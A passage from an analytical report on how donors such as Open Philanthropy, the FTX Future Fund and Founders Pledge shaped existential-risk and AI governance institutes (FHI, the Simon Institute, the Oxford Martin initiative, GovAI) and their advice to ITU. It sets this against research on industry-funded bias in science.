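The figures for the Future of Humanity Institute come mostly from Sandberg, who worked there. Those for the Simon Institute come from its first-year review, Open Philanthropy, and *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a reference page on EA Forum, a forum for effective altruists. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025) records the grant to Oxford's Martin School AI Governance Initiative.

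| Recipient | Funder | Sum and period |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million, 2006–2012; £1.2 million, 2012–2014 |
| | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million, 2013–2016 |
| | Private individuals | £760,000 before 2016 |
| | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million to its researchers, 2015 |
| | European Research Council | €2 million |
| | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million, 2017; £13.3 million, 2018 |
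| Simon Institute | All sources, first year | CHF 144,000 (about $156,000) |
| | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 by July 2022 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $380,000 by July 2022 |
| | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 over two years |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Open Philanthropy | £4,251,555 over four years, awarded March 2025 |
| IBBIS | Founders Pledge | $3 million at its launch in 2024 |

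The 2018 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute was more than three times the combined amount that the Martin School, Amlin and private individuals gave it in its first decade. Open Philanthropy's grants to Oxford listed in the table total about £19 million.

Open Philanthropy also gave Oxford £323,646 for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. Dafoe started a programme on that subject at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, and it became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2021. He now works at Google DeepMind and advises the Oxford Martin initiative. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year, and governments and AI companies asked it for more advice. In his introduction to the report, GovAI's director thanks its donors but does not name them.

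The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge shares people and donors with the Oxford groups. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the Future of Humanity Institute's administrator. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the centre's founders and supporters, is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which created IBBIS, started on a much larger scale. The broadcaster Ted Turner co-founded it in 2001 and pledged $250 million. In 2006 NTI offered the International Atomic Energy Agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a reserve of nuclear fuel, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million or the equivalent in fuel. A private donor was setting terms for a multilateral body, but the terms were public and the plan could go ahead only if governments were willing to contribute.

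### The Simon Institute and its donors

A donor can have a lot of control over an institute without asking for a particular conclusion, as the Simon Institute's first year shows. The institute requested about $600,000 across six proposals to EA Funds, a group of funds linked to effective altruism, and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund rejected a separate application without comment. Founders Pledge thought the institute promising but too new to recommend.

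According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, its funders were mainly worried about its limited experience of avoiding harm in policy work and its ambitious, public plans. They also thought an organisation would be harder to shut down than a grant to two individuals if things went wrong. The EA Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, therefore paid for a minimal version of the institute, to be evaluated after March 2022. The institute accepted a condition not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until then, citing "strategic alignment and coordination" with funders who shared its values.

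The institute could still accept smaller sums. It signed agreements for CHF 50,000 with the Swiss government and CHF 30,000 with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, and private donors gave about CHF 68,000. Together with the $46,000, these sums exceed its reported income, presumably because some of the money arrived later.

The condition limited how fast the institute could grow and who else could become a major supporter, though it did not dictate what the institute said to diplomats. There is a reasonable case for it, because a clumsy campaign at the UN is hard to undo, as the Global Priorities Project had warned in 2017, and a trial period is an inexpensive way to find out whether a new group is competent. But the people who judged the danger were donors from the institute's own movement. The institute reported that supporters with experience of international policy were less worried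 than those who knew the UN less well, but it did not mention anyone asking the UN.

By April 2022 the institute had one full-time employee, whose salary was guaranteed only until June. Its other founder worked there for at most 60 per cent of his time and depended on a job at the University of Geneva. The institute had just applied to the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which gave it $820,000, more than five times its first-year income. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also reversed its decision not to fund the institute and gave over $380,000.

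FTX collapsed that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would be unable to honour many of its commitments, and recipients of money from the FTX group risked having to return it to the company's creditors. It is unclear how much of the $820,000 the Simon Institute had spent by then, or whether it had to repay any. Either way, an organisation that had planned to hire several people with a new grant could have been in serious trouble.

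The institute survived the loss of one very large donor and gained another, Open Philanthropy. The page for Open Philanthropy's grant gives no date, but the grant is missing from the EA Forum's July 2022 list, so it probably came later. It was worth about $730,000 a year, more than four times the institute's first-year income.

The new grant was for general support, which normally leaves the recipient free to decide how to spend the money, but Open Philanthropy placed it within its programme on risks from advanced AI. In 2022 the Simon Institute had planned to work on risk in general until at least 2025, and to hire a specialist AI team only if it could raise about CHF 8 million. The grant's placement may only reflect how Open Philanthropy arranges its budget, but an institute that hopes to renew a grant knows which programme will make the decision. Governments were also turning to AI at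 the time, so a move towards AI by the institute would not show that the donor had caused it.

### A rich institute that could not hire

The Future of Humanity Institute could not spend a large part of the £13.3 million. At its peak, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, it had about 40 staff, and Sandberg recalls desks "crammed into every conceivable space". But it was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had limited capacity to process new appointments. From 2020, the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds.

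Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. GovAI left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Other senior researchers and most of the junior ones also left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He was a party to the dispute, and the faculty would probably describe it differently. A philosophy department might reasonably hesitate to employ dozens of people working on subjects from pandemics to brain emulation, most of them paid by one foundation, when the university would have to deal with their contracts if the money stopped. But as a result, no amount of donor money could keep the institute open.

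Some institutes also depend on a host university, which a list of grants does not show. The university provides colleagues in other fields and a respected name that helps with diplomats, but it also controls the payroll. An independent foundation such as IBBIS or the Simon Institute can hire whom it likes, but is more exposed if a donor loses interest or goes bankrupt. GovAI gave up the protection and prestige of a university department for the freedom to grow, and judging by its own figures, the move has worked so far.

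The closure did less damage to international bodies than it might have, because much of the expertise belonged to individual researchers. Piers Millett was already running IBBIS, and GovAI's researchers had somewhere else to work. But the bodies lost a place where specialists in biology, AI and philosophy worked together, and where an official could ask for a specialist without knowing whom to contact.

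### The case for unrestricted money

Sandberg argues that a large donor can make researchers freer. In its early years, the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes took on less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". Their first big project, an EU-funded one, was on the ethics of human enhancement. They wrote the papers the grant required and tried to keep some time for questions they cared about more.

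Amlin's money was also for a specific subject, whether insurers were creating a shared danger by relying on the same catastrophe models. The work led to a useful scoring system for that risk in 2015, but Sandberg did not consider it a natural fit for the institute. He writes that after Open Philanthropy's grants, the researchers could expand in whatever directions they thought would make the most difference.

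Many small grants don't necessarily make an institute independent. Research councils and insurance companies each decide what work to pay for, so an institute that depends on ten such funders may spend most of its time on their questions. Flexible funding also helps an adviser respond to events. In 2020 the institute's researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project that supplied tailored analysis to officials in several governments, which few grants written in 2018 would have included.

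But Sandberg also describes Open Philanthropy as "aligned with FHI's mission". The institute felt little pressure from its main donor because the two already wanted much the same thing. A donor then has influence mostly by choosing whom to fund. A scholar who thought the UN should pay less attention to human extinction would have been unlikely to receive £13.3 million to develop the idea. That choice affected which opinions had 40 people working on them, without anyone at the institute having to change their mind.

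### What the Telecommunication Union got from Oxford

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, holds a large annual conference in Geneva, AI for Good. The 2025 conference included an AI Governance Dialogue on 10 July for ministers, officials, companies and researchers. ITU's published account of the meeting opens with a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, the initiative's co-director, advised on the event and moderated parts of it.

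ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) is unusually clear about who did what. Sumaya Nur Adan led the drafting of the white paper, "Themes and Trends in AI Governance". Miro Plueckebaum, Luise Eder and Shannon Hong supported her, and Sam Daws and Marta Ziosi contributed. The acknowledgements thank Trager for advising on the Dialogue and moderating sessions, not for writing the paper. Adan and Plueckebaum also made practical suggestions in calls and emails over several months. In the foreword, ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, thanks Trager and his team for helping curate the meeting and calls the white paper theirs.

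The white paper is the first of the report's two parts and takes up about 38 of its 90 pages. The second part describes the meeting and ends with ten "pillars" for governing AI, which ITU credits to the co-chairs (an official from the United Arab Emirates and France's special envoy for AI). A careful reader can therefore distinguish the Oxford team's survey from the meeting's conclusions. It is harder to tell how the team's advice shaped the meeting, because "curating" could mean choosing the subjects and speakers or only commenting on a draft programme.

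#### The agency's side of the exchange

ITU got a survey of a fast-moving field, an experienced moderator and access to other specialists. It thanked the Oxford team for "generous" advice, which suggests that ITU did not pay for the advice, though the word is also commonly used out of politeness. ITU then offered the whole report, and especially the co-chairs' conclusions, as input to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

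ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), a paper for the agency's governing council, says that ITU belongs to the joint secretariat of that Dialogue and of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and that it took an active part in selecting the panel's members. Oxford researchers, including Trager, had sent governments a proposal for the panel's design in 2025, so an official could have come across the team's ideas in both that proposal and an ITU report.

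ITU seems able to manage without Oxford. The council paper lists more than 100 AI activities and over 40 staff who help put together the AI for Good programme. ITU produced one of its other main reports with the United Nations University and another with Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on AI and so has a more obvious commercial interest than a university. But ITU also told its council that its resources needed to keep pace with this work and asked for more money, so it will naturally welcome a good paper from outside.

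Open Philanthropy had awarded the Oxford initiative its £4.25 million four months before the meeting. The grant was for a technical programme to support students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics, and nothing shows that it paid for the white paper. Even so, an institute with secure funding can more easily spare people to help a UN agency. ITU's acknowledgements name the team and list several of Trager's posts, but they don't mention a funder.

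#### The same advisers in other rooms

At the time, Trager was co-director of the Oxford initiative, international governance lead at GovAI and senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government. He also regularly advises leaders in government and industry, according to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative biography, *Robert Trager*.

Trager's work with ITU began at least a year earlier. *AI Governance Day*, ITU's report on the 2024 meeting, thanks him and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, for moderating and for sharing unpublished research and their network of experts. ITU also had him write a preface. Daws and Ziosi compiled the report's examples of national and international initiatives, and two researchers at the think tank RAND commented on the material about computing power.

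The 2024 report lists five research papers as sources. Trager co-wrote two and Reuel co-wrote one. A fourth, an unpublished draft on what governments should "internationalise" in AI governance, has nearly the same title as a paper on Trager's publication list. The moderators probably offered their own work because they knew it best and had it to hand. But the reading list was still written largely by the few people ITU had asked for help, although thousands of researchers work on AI policy.

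Trager spoke on two panels at the AI summit in Seoul in the same month as the 2024 meeting, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). He argued for an international regime under which AI developers and suppliers of computing power would report on their activities. This was open advocacy, which Pielke would defend. Moderating is a different role, closer to the honest broker, and knowing what he had recommended in Seoul would have helped an audience in Geneva judge how he moderated.

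The institute also benefits from the arrangement. It lists the ITU report among its own publications. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits the initiative with "agenda-setting research" that informs debates in the UN, the EU, Britain and the United States, and mentions affiliates in senior roles at the EU's AI office and Britain's AI institute. Such claims of influence help to attract donors and students, so advising a UN agency can help the institute raise money for more advisory work.

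The ITU white paper's table of contents suggests that the Oxford team's interests did not dominate it. Its six themes include jobs, unequal access to AI, technical standards and energy use. Safety is the longest theme, with six of the 24 subsections, and existential risk shares a single subsection with artificial general intelligence and society's resilience. The white paper does cover the team's specialities, such as controls on computing power and ways to verify agreements, but a survey that omitted them would have been incomplete.

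The newest entries on ITU's *Reports and Publications* include 2026 reports on AI standards, universities and autonomous cities, but no 2026 edition of the governance report. The UN held its own Global Dialogue in Geneva just before the 2026 conference, which may have removed the need for a separate ITU meeting. If so, ITU's reliance on Oxford for this report lasted two years and ended without visible difficulty for the agency.

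### Do funders change conclusions or only topics?

Most of the research on this question is about companies, and the largest body of it is in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks for weak methods did not explain the difference, so the bias may come from decisions those checks miss, such as comparing the product with a weak rival treatment or not publishing.

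In nutrition the gap may be wider, but the evidence is thinner. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk, 111 of which declared their funding. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were over seven times as high for articles funded entirely by industry as for those with no industry funding. Because there were so few articles, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from just above one to more than 45.

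Companies also influence what scientists study. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research at a single point in time and found that industry favoured subjects that could lead to products it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed firms promoting whole lines of research that supported their legal and political positions. Even if every study in such a programme were honest, together they could still mislead, because nobody had paid for the studies that would have contradicted them.

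#### The International Life Sciences Institute

The International Life Sciences Institute is the closest parallel to an outside institute that advises international bodies. A Coca-Cola executive founded it in 1978, and food and chemical companies have paid for most of its work. It has presented itself as a scientific organisation that does not lobby. In *Are industry-funded charities promoting "advocacy-led studies" or "evidence-based science"?*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) analysed emails from 17,163 pages of documents released under American freedom-of-information laws. They found people connected with the institute discussing how to use academics to strengthen the industry's position. The institute had also disciplined a regional branch that departed from the message its funders wanted.

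That is evidence of pressure on conclusions as well as a choice of topic. The evidence is limited because one of the paper's authors worked for US Right to Know, the campaign group that obtained the emails and chose whose correspondence to request. The emails show what some people at the institute tried to do, but provide less evidence of how often they succeeded.

In *Making China safe for Coke* (2019), Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist at Harvard, looked for the effect on a government. She interviewed Chinese obesity specialists and studied the newsletters of the institute's Chinese branch, which was housed inside the national disease control agency. Over about 15 years, the branch's obesity work shifted from diet towards exercise, as Coca-Cola preferred, and national policy shifted the same way. This distorted policy by drawing attention away from diet, though officials did not have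 to believe anything false, since exercise is good for people. A single country's history cannot show that policy would otherwise have been different, but the sequence of events and the branch's position inside the agency make influence plausible.

A body can limit an adviser's role without refusing all contact, as WHO did with the institute. In 2006 it barred the institute from helping to set WHO standards for food and water because the institute's members had a financial stake in the result.

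#### From companies to foundations

Research on think tanks relies more on interviews than on counts of favourable results, partly because policy papers are harder than drug trials to classify as favourable or unfavourable. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, studied funding for research on nuclear weapons policy. Their interviewees described some direct censorship, as well as self-censorship and a gradual filtering of perspectives, in which analysts whose views suit the funders are more likely to find work. Interviews are good for learning how pressure works, though people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

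The medical figures should not be applied to philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving does not sell a product that becomes more valuable when the UN worries about extinction, and an institute that found a risk to be smaller than expected would free the foundation's money for other uses. A soft drinks company has much less reason to welcome bad news about its product. The foundation has also paid for work that could have refuted its concerns, as when scientists spent years looking for a mistake in the argument about mirror life.

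The effects on topics and people carry over better, because they do not require a profit motive. A foundation with strong views about what matters will tend to fund researchers who agree, and those researchers will tend to hire one another. Staff who depend on grant renewals may also avoid criticising the donor's priorities, even if the donor would not mind. The Simon Institute's history offers some support for this, since its funders controlled how large it could grow but did not interfere with its message. It does not show that any funder altered a finding.

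A better test would have judges compare advice on the same question from institutes that a particular foundation funds and institutes that it does not, without knowing which group the advice came from. For catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, it would be hard to find enough institutes that the foundation does not fund.
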